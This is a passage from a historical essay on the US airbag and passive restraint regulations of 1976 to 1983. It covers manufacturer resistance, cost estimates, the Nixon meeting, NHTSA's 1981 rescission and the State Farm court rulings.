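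Coleman proposed to win the public over with up to 500,000 demonstration cars, sold over two years starting in September 1978. At least half would have airbags for the whole front seat, at no more than $100, and the rest would have a driver's airbag for $50. On January 18, 1977, two days before he left office, he announced agreements with the manufacturers. Ford would build 140,000 cars with driver's airbags, and General Motors would have the capacity to build 300,000 airbag cars. Volkswagen promised to keep selling cars with automatic belts, and Mercedes-Benz agreed to make a little over 2,000 cars with driver's airbags. But the manufacturers had insisted on a right to withdraw if the department proposed another passive restraint rule, so a successor who wanted a requirement could end the demonstration by proposing one.

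Coleman had some grounds for his pessimism. The interlock had failed only two years before, the House had voted overwhelmingly for Wyman's amendment, and General Motors had sold only about 10,000 airbag cars. Yet polls were more favourable than he thought. A Gallup poll in the summer of 1977 found 46 percent in favour of an airbag requirement and 37 percent against. A survey for the Department of Transportation the next year found about two-to-one support for the passive restraint standard, but the department had an interest in that result, so the Gallup figures are the safer guide. Albaum's conclusion that Coleman somewhat overestimated the resistance seems right. His bigger mistake was probably thinking that a programme he agreed in his last week in office could survive a change of administration.

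### The Adams rule

Brock Adams, President Carter's Secretary of Transportation, reopened the rulemaking in March 1977 and agreed that Coleman's plan was "out the window". He argued that drivers had rebelled against the interlock because it forced them to act, which a passive restraint would not do. The demonstration would also have delayed a decision by five to eight years, just as new fuel economy rules were pushing manufacturers towards smaller cars, which protect occupants less well.

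Adams issued his rule on June 30, 1977. It required passive protection for front-seat occupants in a head-on crash at 30 miles an hour, and lap belts for side crashes and rollovers unless the car gave passive protection in those too. Cars with a wheelbase of more than 114 inches had to comply from September 1, 1981 (model year 1982), those over 100 inches a year later (model year 1983), and all cars by September 1, 1983 (model year 1984). Manufacturers could choose between airbags and automatic belts.

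Joan Claybrook, the new head of NHTSA, had recommended starting a year earlier, in September 1980, and four major airbag suppliers also wanted a 1980 start. She later said that Adams's staff worried about a phase-in beginning during his planned Senate campaign that year. There were also better reasons to wait. Edward Cole, the retired president of General Motors and a longtime supporter of airbags, had testified that the industry needed more time, and other senior NHTSA officials agreed that the manufacturers' design and tooling work justified the delay. But the extra year hurt the rule's prospects. On Claybrook's schedule, large cars with passive restraints would have reached showrooms two months before the presidential election of November 1980. The next administration could still have withdrawn the rule, but manufacturers would already have spent the money to comply for their largest cars.

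The rule first survived a challenge in Congress. Representative E. G. Shuster of Pennsylvania introduced a resolution to reject it seven minutes after Adams finished his press conference, and 162 members co-sponsored the resolution. A House committee narrowly set it aside on October 12, 1977, and the Senate defeated a similar resolution by 65 votes to 31. Because a veto needed both houses, either result was enough to save the rule.

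Two sets of opponents then challenged the rule in court for opposite reasons. Ralph Nader and the Center for Auto Safety, which he had helped start, said it allowed too much time to comply. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, said NHTSA had too little evidence that airbags worked and had ignored public opinion. A federal appeals court in Washington unanimously upheld the rule in February 1979. In *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979), the court noted that the 1972 version had "foundered both in the courts and in Congress". The judges agreed with the foundation that NHTSA had to consider how the public would react, because a system that motorists disable is hardly practicable. But they found that Adams had addressed this by distinguishing passive restraints from the interlock.

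The standard had now cleared both obstacles, more than two years before it was due to take effect. Meanwhile, Congress barred NHTSA from spending money to enforce it in the 1979 and 1980 fiscal years, though this was symbolic because there was nothing yet to enforce. Manufacturers increasingly planned to comply by installing automatic belts, and in June 1980 General Motors cancelled its airbags for the 1982 model year.

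Claybrook tried to save the airbag through a deal in Congress with Senator John Warner of Virginia. The standard would start a year later, with small cars first, and in return the largest manufacturers would have to offer optional airbags on at least one line of cars. The Senate passed it in September 1980. The House rejected it twice, the second time on December 4 by three votes. The 1977 rule stood unchanged at the end of 1980, eight months before its first deadline.

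The table gives the main versions and leaves out the many smaller amendments and clarifications among the roughly 60 notices.

| Version | Deadline for passive protection in cars | What ended or postponed it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1969 advance notice | January 1, 1972 | Manufacturers asked for more time, and NHTSA proposed a later date |
| May 1970 proposal | January 1, 1973, all seats | NHTSA allowed more time in the final rule |
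| November 1970 rule | July 1, 1973, front seats; July 1, 1974, rear seats | Every manufacturer asked for changes |
| March 1971 rule | August 15, 1973, front seats; August 15, 1975, all seats | The White House intervened, and NHTSA added the interlock option |
| February 1972 rule | August 15, 1975 | The Sixth Circuit rejected the test dummy in December 1972, and NHTSA extended the date in 1975 |
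| March 1974 proposal | 1977 model year, front seats | NHTSA never made it final |
| 1975 extension | After August 31, 1976 | NHTSA extended the options again |
| August 1976 extension | After August 31, 1977 | Coleman suspended the requirement in December 1976 |
| December 1976 decision | None; up to 500,000 demonstration cars | Adams proposed a new rule in March 1977, which released the manufacturers |
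| June 1977 rule | September 1, 1981, to September 1, 1983, by size of car | Still in place at the end of 1980; NHTSA rescinded it in 1981 |

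## Why the car makers resisted

In May 1970 Edward Cole, the president of General Motors, told an international conference that passive restraints should be a top national priority and that the airbag, which his company called the "air cushion", had by far the greatest potential. In May 1975 General Motors told NHTSA that it opposed a passive restraint requirement and had no plans to sell airbags after the 1976 model year. By then every car maker opposed the requirement.

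Ford had been the first to turn against airbags. In June 1970, ten months after its airbag failed to inflate in front of the press, its chief body engineer argued that lap belts could provide a comparable benefit if 60 percent of people wore them. By November Ford was threatening to sue, and in June 1971 it bought advertisements against the rule. Joan Claybrook told Albaum that the failure had turned Henry Ford II against airbags. It may have contributed, but the danger to a standing child was a better reason to slow down.

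General Motors took longer because its managers disagreed. Its chairman, James Roche, was very negative about airbags, while Cole pushed the work forward. But in June 1973 Cole wrote to the Secretary of Transportation that the main advantage of airbags over belts appeared to be convenience, and asked him to defer the requirement indefinitely. The oil embargo began that October, and new car sales fell 23 percent in 1974. Buyers moved to small cars, for which airbags were hardest to design. Cole, the company's most powerful supporter of airbags, retired in September 1974.

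### What an airbag would cost

Car makers' most persistent objection was price, and in 1975 it was a serious one. General Motors said airbags would add $218 to the price of a car, reduce new car sales by 5 percent and eliminate more than 100,000 jobs. It had already spent $60 million on airbags and said it was losing $250 on each system it sold. Fitting them to every model would take another $400 million and four years.

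NHTSA, which drew on suppliers' figures, usually put the cost at about half what the car makers did. The table gives the main estimates for front-seat airbags and their equivalents in 2024 dollars, calculated with the US consumer price index and rounded to the nearest $10.

| Year | Whose estimate | Dollars at the time | 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Ford | $100 | $770 |
| 1971 | NHTSA, from suppliers' information | About $50 | $390 |
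| 1974 | Car makers, as quoted in Congress | $200 to $300 | $1,270 to $1,910 |
| 1974 | NHTSA, extra cost over belts with an interlock | $110 | $700 |
| 1975 | General Motors | $218 | $1,270 |
| 1976 | Department of Transportation | $97 | $530 |
| 1977 | Department of Transportation | $112 | $580 |
| 1977 | General Motors | $193 | $1,000 |
| 1977 | Ford | $235 | $1,220 |

Two companies could agree about every part in an airbag and still have estimates this far apart, because the cost per car depends heavily on how many cars share the fixed costs. If parts and labour cost *v* per car and a company spends *F* on development and tools, the cost per car is *v* + *F*/(*nT*), where *n* is the number of cars it builds each year and *T* is the number of years over which it writes off the investment.

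If *F* is General Motors' $400 million, the fixed cost is $80 a car at a million cars a year over five years. If the company writes it off over two years instead, the fixed cost is $200 a car. If it tools up for a million cars a year but sells only 100,000 a year, the fixed cost over five years is $800 a car. A company planning for 100,000 would buy fewer tools, but its fixed costs would not fall by nine-tenths. Parts also become cheaper at high volume because suppliers can automate.

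Abeles (2004), in *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology*, found that the cost of airbags fell dramatically once production grew. The industry's forecasts tended to be too high, sometimes deliberately, because companies assumed small production runs and unusual write-off periods. Government and advocacy groups often guessed too low. Abeles was a master's student working on a project sponsored by California's air quality regulator, which makes the criticism of the low estimates more persuasive. The true cost of a mass-produced airbag was probably between the two sets of estimates in the table.

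The predicted collapse in sales never came. The Department of Transportation had itself expected airbags to reduce industry sales by 220,000 to 430,000 vehicles in the first year, or roughly 2 to 4 percent, before sales returned to normal. Abeles concludes that when airbags did become standard, the effect on industry sales was negligible, although manufacturers passed most of the cost on to buyers. But many more people wanted airbags by then, so the result does not prove that General Motors was wrong about what would have happened in the mid-1970s.

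### The meeting in the Oval Office

On April 27, 1971, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, Ford's president, took their complaint about costs to President Richard Nixon. They met with Nixon and his domestic affairs assistant, John Ehrlichman, for 35 minutes, and Nixon's secret recording system taped the conversation. Another assistant, Peter Flanigan, had worried beforehand that the press would say Nixon had sold out to the car companies. He had also told Nixon in a briefing paper that Ford called the airbag deadline impractical, while General Motors had basically said it could comply.

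Henry Ford talked at length about pollution controls. Iacocca then talked about the cost of safety rules, and of airbags in particular. The Cry Wolf Project's *Auto Safety*, a web page that collects industry warnings about regulation, quotes him on the tape as saying "safety has really killed all of our business" and that the company had reached "the despair point". But new car sales rose 22 percent that year, after a 12 percent fall in 1970 that was partly due to a strike at General Motors.

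Nixon replied that "we can't have a completely safe society or safe highways or safe cars". He promised to see what he could do about airbags and told Ehrlichman to speak to Volpe.

The typist who transcribed the tape marked much of what Nixon said about the airbag rule as unintelligible, so the evidence for his order comes from other sources. Ehrlichman testified in 1994 that Nixon later told him to have Volpe stop the regulations. Testimony 23 years after the event would be weak alone, but Flanigan reported the same instruction in a memorandum to Nixon in August 1971. Volpe objected strenuously and wrote to Nixon by hand, asking him to reverse the decision. The next day Nixon met Roche of General Motors, who warned him about bags inflating by accident and said the company could not meet the 1973 deadline with airbags. Nixon then told Volpe the decision was final. According to Albaum, Nixon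 also wanted an aide to call the executives, tell them their arguments had impressed him, and ask for a political contribution.

By September, negotiations with the manufacturers had produced the version of the rule with the interlock option and a two-year delay. Flanigan told Nixon that the domestic manufacturers found it entirely acceptable, but that "for political purposes" they would say they had wanted a later date. This is unusually direct evidence that the companies' public statements about what they could manage differed from what they said in private. It does not show that they were ready to build airbags in 1971. Flanigan had also reported that the heads of the three largest companies all said the technology did not yet exist, and that only Cole would suggest a date, mid-1974.

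### Reliability and blame

An airbag may sit unused for ten years and then have to work perfectly within a few hundredths of a second, and it must never go off by mistake. Ford told the 1970 conference that this required the reliability of a spacecraft. Two experimental units failed in public in the spring of 1972, one because of a faulty crimp and the other because of bad soldering.

The Department of Transportation estimated in 1977 that an airbag would go off by accident on the road about once in every 200 occupants' lifetimes. For some 200 million people, that would mean a million accidental inflations over one lifetime, or around 14,000 a year. The department thought its estimate was too high because General Motors had since fixed the defects behind the early cases. The consequences also seemed mild, since drivers kept control when General Motors set off bags without warning, as they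 had in the tests NHTSA reported in 1969.

Children were a harder problem. At a 1972 conference, researchers working for General Motors reported that a bag could seriously injure or kill a baboon tied close to it in place of a small child. General Motors engineers reported good results at the same conference with dummies of three-year-olds. They had varied the speed of inflation, used porous fabric and made the bag unroll from the lower part of the instrument panel.

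Supporters of airbags tended to play down the danger to children. In 1975 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety watched 4,602 children leaving shopping malls by car and found only 123 sitting or standing where a bag would hit them early in its inflation. But that is one child in 37, which adds up to a lot of children over all car journeys. Airbags later killed children, so the manufacturers deserve credit for raising this objection. Their case for waiting was weaker, since General Motors' own engineers had already shown ways to reduce the risk.

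Companies also worried that airbags would make juries more likely to blame them. A family would probably blame the crash if a driver without an airbag died against the steering wheel, but they could blame the manufacturer if an airbag broke the driver's neck or failed to open. A company could therefore prevent many deaths by installing airbags and still face more lawsuits. General Motors' airbags had led to five product liability suits by April 1976, and Ford agreed to Coleman's demonstration only if it could find suitable insurance.

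Allstate, the insurer that campaigned hardest for airbags, responded by offering to insure General Motors against such claims at the same rate whether or not the cars had airbags. Allstate had an interest in the outcome, but it would have lost money if it had underestimated the risk. Its offer suggests that the manufacturers overestimated the risk, or at least that they could have paid an insurer to cover it.

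### General Motors puts airbags on the road

General Motors was the only company to try selling full front-seat airbags to the public in the 1970s. It began with 1,000 Chevrolet Impalas in the 1973 model year, many of which went to company fleets, including Allstate's. The cars had no seat belts, because General Motors still intended airbags to replace them, but Allstate added belts to the ones it bought. From the 1974 to the 1976 model years, General Motors offered airbags as an option on Cadillacs and some Buicks and Oldsmobiles. It could have equipped 100,000 cars a year but sold 10,243 in total.

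As an experiment, this had several weaknesses. Buyers chose the airbag and may have been more careful drivers than average. All the cars were large, so the results showed little about airbags in small ones. The biggest problem was that there were too few cars. By May 1975 they had accumulated 11,000 years of driving in total and only 44 deployments, mostly at low speeds. At that rate, 10,000 cars would produce about 40 deployments a year, few of them in crashes that might otherwise have killed someone. The 100,000 cars that General Motors originally planned for 1974 would have produced about 400 a year.

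By April 1976 NHTSA knew of 89 airbag deployments in crashes, with four deaths and 20 moderate or severe injuries. One of the dead was an unrestrained infant who had been lying on the front seat when the driver braked hard. Two of the other fatal crashes destroyed the passenger compartment, so no restraint could have helped much. Airbags had also inflated accidentally six times, three of them in service garages. A fire, a worn wire and a badly made sensor caused the others.

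People drew opposite conclusions from these small numbers. Charles Kahane, a NHTSA statistician, calculated that four deaths were more than one should expect if airbags were 55 percent effective, as the agency had assumed. He later said he had meant to show that the estimate was too high, not that airbags were useless. A year after his calculation, the department compared all the airbag cars with similar cars without airbags. It found 38 injuries of at least moderate severity where it would have expected 91, a reduction of 58 percent. Albaum notes that the reduction was not statistically significant.

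Both calculations were reasonable, but the data were too limited to answer the question. The trial showed that General Motors could build airbags that usually worked, but not how many lives they would save. Field data were scarce largely because General Motors had sold so few airbags, and the company then cited that scarcity as a reason not to require them.

### Did anyone want airbags?

The company said sales were low because people did not want to buy airbags. In 1975 it surveyed 475 buyers of new full-size Oldsmobiles by telephone. Sixty-eight percent had been at least somewhat aware of the option, 11 percent had considered it and 3 percent had bought it. More than half thought that airbags would be beneficial if every car had them, but only 1 percent would be very interested in buying one for $300, and about a third would be at $100. The fuel crisis also hurt airbag sales, because the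 option was available only on large cars, whose sales plummeted at the time.

Critics replied that General Motors had hardly tried to sell airbags. Albert Karr of the *Wall Street Journal* tried to buy an airbag car in 1976 and met resistance. He then surveyed buyers and dealers, and reported that the company and its dealers had discouraged sales. Cole, by then retired, told him that a car maker has to create a desire for an option like the airbag and that General Motors had not done so. In 1979 Elliott Estes, the company's president, admitted on television that it "didn't really push" them.

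General Motors also had encouraging market research that it did not publish for years. In 1971 it showed films of airbags and automatic belts to 630 recent car buyers near Chicago. About half preferred the airbag, both before and after they heard the company's price estimates. Chrysler published its own survey of 270 couples, of whom 84 percent preferred seat belts and 3 percent airbags. But the company had given them a list of many disadvantages of airbags and few of belts, so the survey is weak evidence of what buyers preferred.

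NHTSA later hired the consultancy National Analysts to investigate, and the firm found no evidence that General Motors had lacked commitment. It blamed unenthusiastic dealers and customer worries that the company's limited market research had missed. It also warned that people who express interest in a product often do not buy it. This is a fair criticism of the airbag's supporters, who relied on polls.

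Both explanations are probably partly right. Demand at $300 was weak, and a salesman who steered customers away from airbags made it weaker. But the Oldsmobile survey showed that demand depended heavily on price. If a third of buyers were interested at $100, General Motors could have sold enough airbags to bring the cost down, though it would have had to accept losses first. The 10,243 sales were of an expensive, poorly promoted option on large cars during a fuel crisis, so they are poor evidence of what people would have thought of a cheap airbag that came with every car.

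### Belts as the cheaper answer

The argument for seat belts was the best one the manufacturers had. In 1973 four General Motors engineers went through 706 fatal crashes and judged which of the victims each type of restraint would have saved:

| Restraint | Share of deaths prevented |
|---|---|
| Lap belt, worn by everyone | 17 percent |
| Air cushion alone | 18 percent |
| Air cushion and lap belt, worn by everyone | 29 percent |
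| Lap and shoulder belts, worn by everyone | 31 percent |

If this was right, an airbag protected people about as well as a lap belt but cost more. Allstate's actuary John Trees objected that nobody had tested how reliable such judgments were. He added that about half the cases came from a General Motors insurance subsidiary that covered only damage to the customer's own car, so its files contained too many single-car crashes, which are more severe than others. General Motors' later work was less believable. In 1977 it claimed that airbags, even combined with lap belts worn at the usual rate, would save fewer lives than the belts people were already wearing. Brock Adams rejected this as a long series of judgments by the company's own employees.

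But the government's own figures supported the argument for belts almost as strongly. In June 1976 the Department of Transportation estimated that if 70 percent of people wore lap and shoulder belts, the belts would prevent about as many deaths as full front-seat airbags, at $60 a car instead of $190. The benefits would be 7.6 times the cost for belts and 2.2 times the cost for airbags.

The argument then depended on raising belt use to 70 percent, but advertising did not work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety showed belt messages in prime time to half of 13,000 cable television subscribers and found no difference in belt use between the two groups. After the car makers paid for a campaign in Grand Rapids, Michigan, in 1977, the share of drivers who claimed to wear belts always or most of the time rose from 29 to 41 percent. But observers watching the roads found belt use of 13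 percent there, compared with 12 percent in Milwaukee, which had no campaign.

Belt laws worked, though less well than the department's arithmetic implied. In Ontario, drivers' belt use rose from 23 percent before its 1976 law to 75 percent just after it, then slipped to 51 percent by June, on the insurance institute's count. The provincial government put it at 66 percent and reported 13 percent fewer deaths in the first half of the year. Researchers from several countries reported that deaths and serious injuries fell by 10 to 20 percent. That was less than they would have predicted from the protection belts give a wearer, because the drivers most likely to crash were also the least likely to obey the law.

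The manufacturers supported belt laws, and their trade association hired a full-time lobbyist to promote them. But no state had passed one. When Claybrook wrote to the governors in August 1978 to ask about the chances of a belt law, all 27 who had replied by December were pessimistic. So the companies were recommending a cheaper remedy that they could not enact themselves and that Congress and the states kept refusing. Such laws came later, but a regulator who waited for them in the 1970s would have left about four in five drivers unprotected.

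### Why no company moved alone

Even a company that believed in airbags had reasons not to be the first to make them standard. Its early production runs would be small, so each airbag might cost it $200, an expense its competitors would avoid. If it raised its prices, some buyers would choose a cheaper car that looked just as good. If it kept its prices the same, it would lose money on every sale, as General Motors did. It would also be the only company facing lawsuits over airbag injuries. A competitor that waited could buy better and cheaper parts from suppliers who had gained experience filling the first company's orders. Every company might have preferred that all cars have $100 airbags, but each would still have done best by waiting.

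Before anyone was asking for airbags, General Motors had more or less made it policy to keep safety devices optional. Frederic Donner, then its head, told a Senate subcommittee that in a competitive market such devices had to remain optional "until a very high proportion of the customers select the item", unless there were compelling reasons to make them standard, a remark included in the Cry Wolf Project's collection. This reasoning is close to circular for a device whose price depends on volume, because the price stays high until many people choose the device, and few will choose it at that price.

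Suppliers faced the same problem. By 1975 all the main ones had stopped work on producing airbags, and most had suspended investment in research. Allied Chemical told NHTSA that it did not expect to make airbags on any meaningful scale unless a federal requirement led the car companies to place large orders.

A rule that binds every manufacturer changes these calculations. No competitor can undercut a company by leaving the device out, and suppliers can count on enough orders to justify automated factories. Companies still face lawsuits, but none stands out for installing something its competitors left out. Cole had resisted a requirement in 1974, but in January 1977, after he had retired, he wrote to William Haddon, by then head of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, that only a requirement would get passive restraints started and that "another test will prove nothing". Volvo had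 petitioned NHTSA for a rule in October 1973, complaining that the delay had made it do work it might have to throw away.

Under a universal rule, a hidden fault in the device reaches everyone at once. Cole had also warned in 1970 that tooling up the whole industry for the same model year would be a staggering job. A phase-in reduces both problems, and Adams included one in the 1977 rule. A universal rule also makes people who already wear their belts pay for protection they need less than others do.

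One weakness of the 1977 rule was that it also allowed automatic belts. Volkswagen already sold them, and General Motors began offering them on its small Chevette in 1978. A company that chose airbags would still compete with cars that met the same rule for less money, so the rule largely solved the first-mover problem for passive restraints in general, but not for airbags.

Abeles found that Mercedes-Benz and Chrysler, which led the introduction of airbags in the 1980s, gained a reputation for safety that helped them sell cars in general. But that advantage depended on buyers caring about airbags, and in the 1970s the companies had little reason to expect that they would.

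Car makers also had good reason to doubt that the government would ever enforce a deadline. The White House had intervened, the court had rejected the test dummy, and the deadline had been extended repeatedly. Abeles lists car makers' belief that they could defeat the regulation among the barriers to adoption, alongside cost and liability. If a company spent $400 million to meet a deadline and the government then withdrew the rule, it would be worse off than competitors that had not spent the money.

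## The 1981 rescission and the State Farm ruling

In October 1981 NHTSA withdrew its 1977 rule requiring passive restraints. The notice, *Federal motor vehicle safety standards occupant crash protection*, cancelled the requirement for large and mid-size cars, due to take effect in September 1982, and for small cars, due a year later. By the time of the withdrawal, car makers had spent about 35 percent of the $550 million they had budgeted for passive restraints, according to *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Department of Transportation* (1982), a decision by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that had upheld the 1977 rule.

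Andrew Lewis, President Reagan's Secretary of Transportation, had reopened the rule in February, about a month after taking office. He said the economy had changed since 1977. Unemployment was high, car sales were very low, and even the largest American manufacturers were losing money. On April 6 the White House press office announced a package called "Actions to Help the U.S. Auto Industry", which included a one-year delay for large cars and a proposal to drop the whole requirement.

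In October NHTSA gave a different main reason, which was that the requirement would probably do little for safety.

### How the car makers' plans became a reason for repeal

In 1977 NHTSA expected manufacturers to put airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the other 40 percent. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent. NHTSA changed its forecast because of those plans, but in its 1981 analysis it still considered the basic airbag technology sound.

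Cost explains much of this change. NHTSA estimated that passive restraints, nearly all of them belts, would cost an average of $89 per car, including $15 for extra fuel over the car's life. Airbags would cost $200 to $330 if every car had them, and up to $1,200 if a company made only 10,000 a year. The shift to smaller cars also counted against airbags.

Most of the planned belts would be detachable, and NHTSA argued that once an owner detached one, it became a manual belt. The evidence about the companies' plans was weaker than the agency suggested. Of the sixteen manufacturers that commented, only General Motors and Chrysler said outright that they would use detachable belts. Three others expected to, five predicted that the industry would, and six did not say. The D.C. Circuit still found the agency's forecast reasonable.

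NHTSA had let the companies choose the device, and they had chosen detachable belts, which were cheap. NHTSA then withdrew the rule because it decided that these belts would achieve little, so the companies' plan for complying with the requirement led to its removal. Neither court found that they had chosen the belts to escape the rule, and the price difference is enough to explain the choice. But a company that had planned to install airbags would have given NHTSA a reason to keep the rule.

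The agency could have disallowed detachable belts instead. Its standard called for protection "by means that require no action by vehicle occupants", and the D.C. Circuit pointed out that if detachable belts worked as badly as NHTSA predicted, they were arguably not passive restraints. But NHTSA had allowed them since 1974, so the car makers could fairly say they were following the agency's rule.

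### Thirteen percentage points

The value of automatic belts depended on how much they increased belt use. NHTSA put nationwide use at 11 percent and calculated that the requirement would justify its cost if use rose to 24 percent.

The requirement would cost about $1 billion a year, which at $89 a car implies roughly 11 million new cars. NHTSA estimated that raising belt use from 11 to 60 percent would eventually prevent 8,750 deaths and 176,900 serious injuries a year, and save up to $4.3 billion a year in insurance premiums. If the benefits grow in proportion to belt use, each percentage point prevents about 180 deaths and saves $88 million in premiums. A 13-point rise would then prevent about 2,300 deaths a year and save $1.1 billion, slightly more than the cost, while a 5-point rise would prevent about 900 deaths and save $440 million, less than half the cost.

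NHTSA would not predict even 5 points, saying it could not tell whether the true figure would be nearer to zero or to something like 5 or 10. It also feared that people might see the requirement as "an expensive example of ineffective regulation", cut the belts out of their cars and resist later efforts to get them to buckle up. Drivers who already wore belts would also have to pay for equipment that gave them no extra protection.

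NHTSA promised a large educational campaign, which it said would be at least as effective as detachable automatic belts and much cheaper. Past campaigns had barely changed belt use. Raymond Peck, the head of NHTSA, had told a hearing in August that the campaign would go ahead whatever happened to the rule, so it was not really an alternative.

### What drivers did with automatic belts

Volkswagen had sold about 350,000 Rabbits with automatic belts between 1975 and 1980, and General Motors had sold about 21,000 Chevettes with them in model years 1978 to 1980. NHTSA compared belt use in these cars with belt use in the same models with manual belts. The table gives the results as the U.S. Supreme Court reported them.

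| Car | Ignition interlock? | Use of manual belts | Use of automatic belts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Rabbit, 1975 to 1980 | Yes | 34 percent | 84 percent | 50 points |
| Chevrolet Chevette, 1978 and 1979 | Yes | 34 percent | 72 percent | 38 points |
| Chevrolet Chevette, 1980 | No | 31 percent | 70 percent | 39 points |

These increases are three to four times the 13 points NHTSA needed. But even with manual belts, drivers of these cars buckled up about three times as often as the average American, so NHTSA considered two ways to apply the results to everyone else. In one set of Volkswagen data, belt use rose from 36 to 81 percent. Adding the same 45 points to the national 11 percent gives 56 percent. Multiplying 11 percent by the same ratio, about 2.3, gives 25 percent, barely above the 24 percent threshold.

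NHTSA then argued that even the lower figure was too high, for four reasons:

- **Car size:** Rabbits and Chevettes were subcompacts, and people wore belts more in small cars (17 percent in subcompacts, compared with 8 percent in full-size cars).
- **Type of owner:** Rabbit owners had more education and higher incomes than average, and such people wore belts more.
- **Choice:** someone who has chosen to buy an automatic belt is more likely to use it than someone who has to buy one.
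- **Pressure to use the belt:** the Rabbits and the earlier Chevettes would not start unless the belt was fastened. (The 1974 ban still let a company install an interlock voluntarily.)

NHTSA relied most on the interlock, which it claimed accounted for four-fifths of the increase in belt use in the Rabbits. That would reverse the result, because the remaining one-fifth of the 50-point increase is 10 points, which would raise national use only to 21 percent. With the multiplication method, the increase from 34 to 44 percent implies national use of about 14 percent.

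The D.C. Circuit found the claim undocumented and cited NHTSA's own analysis as evidence against it. After General Motors dropped the interlock in 1980, the increase in belt use was as large as before. In a survey of Volkswagen owners, 67 percent said they would use the automatic belt without an interlock. A study of rental cars found shoulder belt use of 15 percent with interlocks and 13 percent without. NHTSA's staff had also written that choice had generally not biased the data, because some owners had not known they were getting automatic belts and others had wanted the car for other features.

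The court was right that little evidence supported the four-fifths figure. But the 1980 Chevette was weaker evidence than it looks, because only the lap part of its belt came undone. The shoulder part stayed attached, which NHTSA counted as pressure to use the belt. None of these cars had the kind of belt most manufacturers were planning, one that an owner could easily undo completely, with no interlock to discourage it. Nobody knew how people would use such a belt, and NHTSA had not tested prototypes to find out.

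### The insurers go to court

State Farm, the National Association of Independent Insurers, a car owners' group and several individuals challenged the withdrawal. The insurers expected passive restraints to reduce their claims. The car makers' association and the Pacific Legal Foundation, which had sued to stop the 1977 rule, supported NHTSA. The United Auto Workers filed a brief against the withdrawal, even though Lewis had cited unemployment when he reopened the rule.

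The D.C. Circuit ruled for the insurers in June 1982. Judge Abner Mikva's opinion gave three grounds:

1. NHTSA had "not one iota of evidence" that belt use would rise by less than 13 points. If it was uncertain, it should have looked for more evidence or justified its refusal to do so.
2. It had not properly considered requiring continuous belts, which an occupant cannot unbuckle. In an emergency, a release lets out enough slack for the person to climb out.
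3. It had not considered requiring airbags alone.

Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result but relied mainly on the first ground.

NHTSA had at least discussed continuous belts, in about a third of a page. The agency thought Congress would dislike them, as it had the interlock, and that they would make people more afraid of being trapped after a crash. But only 7 percent of people in the agency's own survey gave that fear as a reason for not wearing a belt. In 1978 NHTSA had also said it did not expect the belts' release to cause serious problems for people getting out.

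NHTSA's treatment of airbags is harder to defend. The 280-page analysis behind the decision included 15 pages on whether to exempt the middle front seat, but none on the effects of requiring airbags in every car. NHTSA wrote that analysing airbags or continuous belts would be "a mythical paper exercise" because the industry intended to install something else.

Mikva suspected that concern for the industry's finances had distorted the agency's reasoning. Peck gave this suspicion some support on the day he announced the decision, when he said at a press conference that his staff had all argued in some way for keeping the standard. The industry's losses were real, and Mikva accepted that they might justify a delay. They were a poor argument for permanent repeal, because a recession would end and the requirement would cover cars built for decades afterwards.

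### The part all nine justices agreed on

The government and the car makers appealed. The U.S. Supreme Court heard *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States v. State Farm* on April 26, 1983. Solicitor General Rex Lee said the main question was who had to bear the burden of uncertainty. If an agency could not withdraw a rule until it had disproved the predictions behind it, he argued, whichever policy came first would usually win. No law had ever required passive restraints, and Lewis had not ruled out any option for the future. One justice asked whether Lewis could lawfully have withdrawn the rule in February without making any findings. Lee said he would have defended that too, though it might have been harder.

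Lloyd Cutler, representing the car makers, added that an agency could give its uncertainty as a reason and did not have to establish facts. He also said that NHTSA would have needed a new proposal and another round of comments to adopt an airbags-only rule, because its April 1981 notice had not listed that option.

The Court announced its decision on June 24, 1983. Under federal law, a court may set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious". Justice White's opinion set out four ways in which a decision would normally fail this test:

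- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation contradicted the evidence in front of it.
- Its explanation was too implausible to be a difference of opinion or a product of expertise.

The test is meant to be narrow. Judges may not replace the agency's judgment with their own, but they also may not supply reasons the agency did not give.

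The Court rejected the car makers' argument that judges should review the withdrawal of a rule as leniently as a refusal to make one. The 1966 Act allowed people to challenge orders "revoking" standards on the same terms as orders establishing them. An agency that has adopted a rule has also already concluded that the rule serves the law's purpose, so it must explain why it is withdrawing it. But the Court also rejected Mikva's view that votes in Congress between 1974 and 1980 had shown support for passive restraints and so required NHTSA to give stronger reasons than usual.

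All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed the test on airbags. Even if detachable belts were useless, that only justified barring manufacturers from using them to comply, not giving up on airbags, which the agency still considered effective. White wrote in the Supreme Court's opinion that for nearly a decade the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" and lost, and that NHTSA could not revoke the standard just because the industry had picked a belt that did not work. His description of the industry fits Ford better than General Motors, which sold airbags for part of that decade.

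The car makers' lawyers argued against an airbags-only rule, partly because airbags would be difficult to fit in small cars and might provoke public hostility. The justices would not consider these reasons because NHTSA had not given them itself. The Court did not require agencies to study every conceivable alternative, but it expected NHTSA to consider an airbags-only rule because airbags were already one of the two main ways to meet the existing standard. If more comments were needed, the Court said, NHTSA could have suspended the requirement while it collected them.

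NHTSA's own figures are enough for a rough version of the calculation it left out. At $200 to $330 each, airbags in 11 million cars would have cost $2.2 billion to $3.7 billion a year. In July 1980 the agency had estimated that passive restraints in every car would save 9,000 more lives a year, close to the 8,750 it expected from 60 percent belt use, which it associated with savings of up to $4.3 billion in insurance premiums. On these numbers, an airbags-only rule could have paid for itself. But the 9,000 estimate was based on a mix of airbags and belts, and General Motors had long disputed the government's estimates of how well airbags worked. So if NHTSA had done the analysis, it might have found defensible grounds to reject an airbags-only rule.

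### The five-to-four split over detachable belts

The justices ruled five to four that NHTSA had also been too quick to dismiss detachable belts, though White's majority opinion called this a closer question. The majority agreed with the car makers that serious uncertainty can justify withdrawing a rule, and that NHTSA did not need direct evidence that the belts would fail. It also let the agency decide how far the Rabbit and Chevette data applied to other cars. But it said NHTSA had to explain its conclusion from the evidence it had, and had failed to consider that people might leave the belts attached out of inertia.

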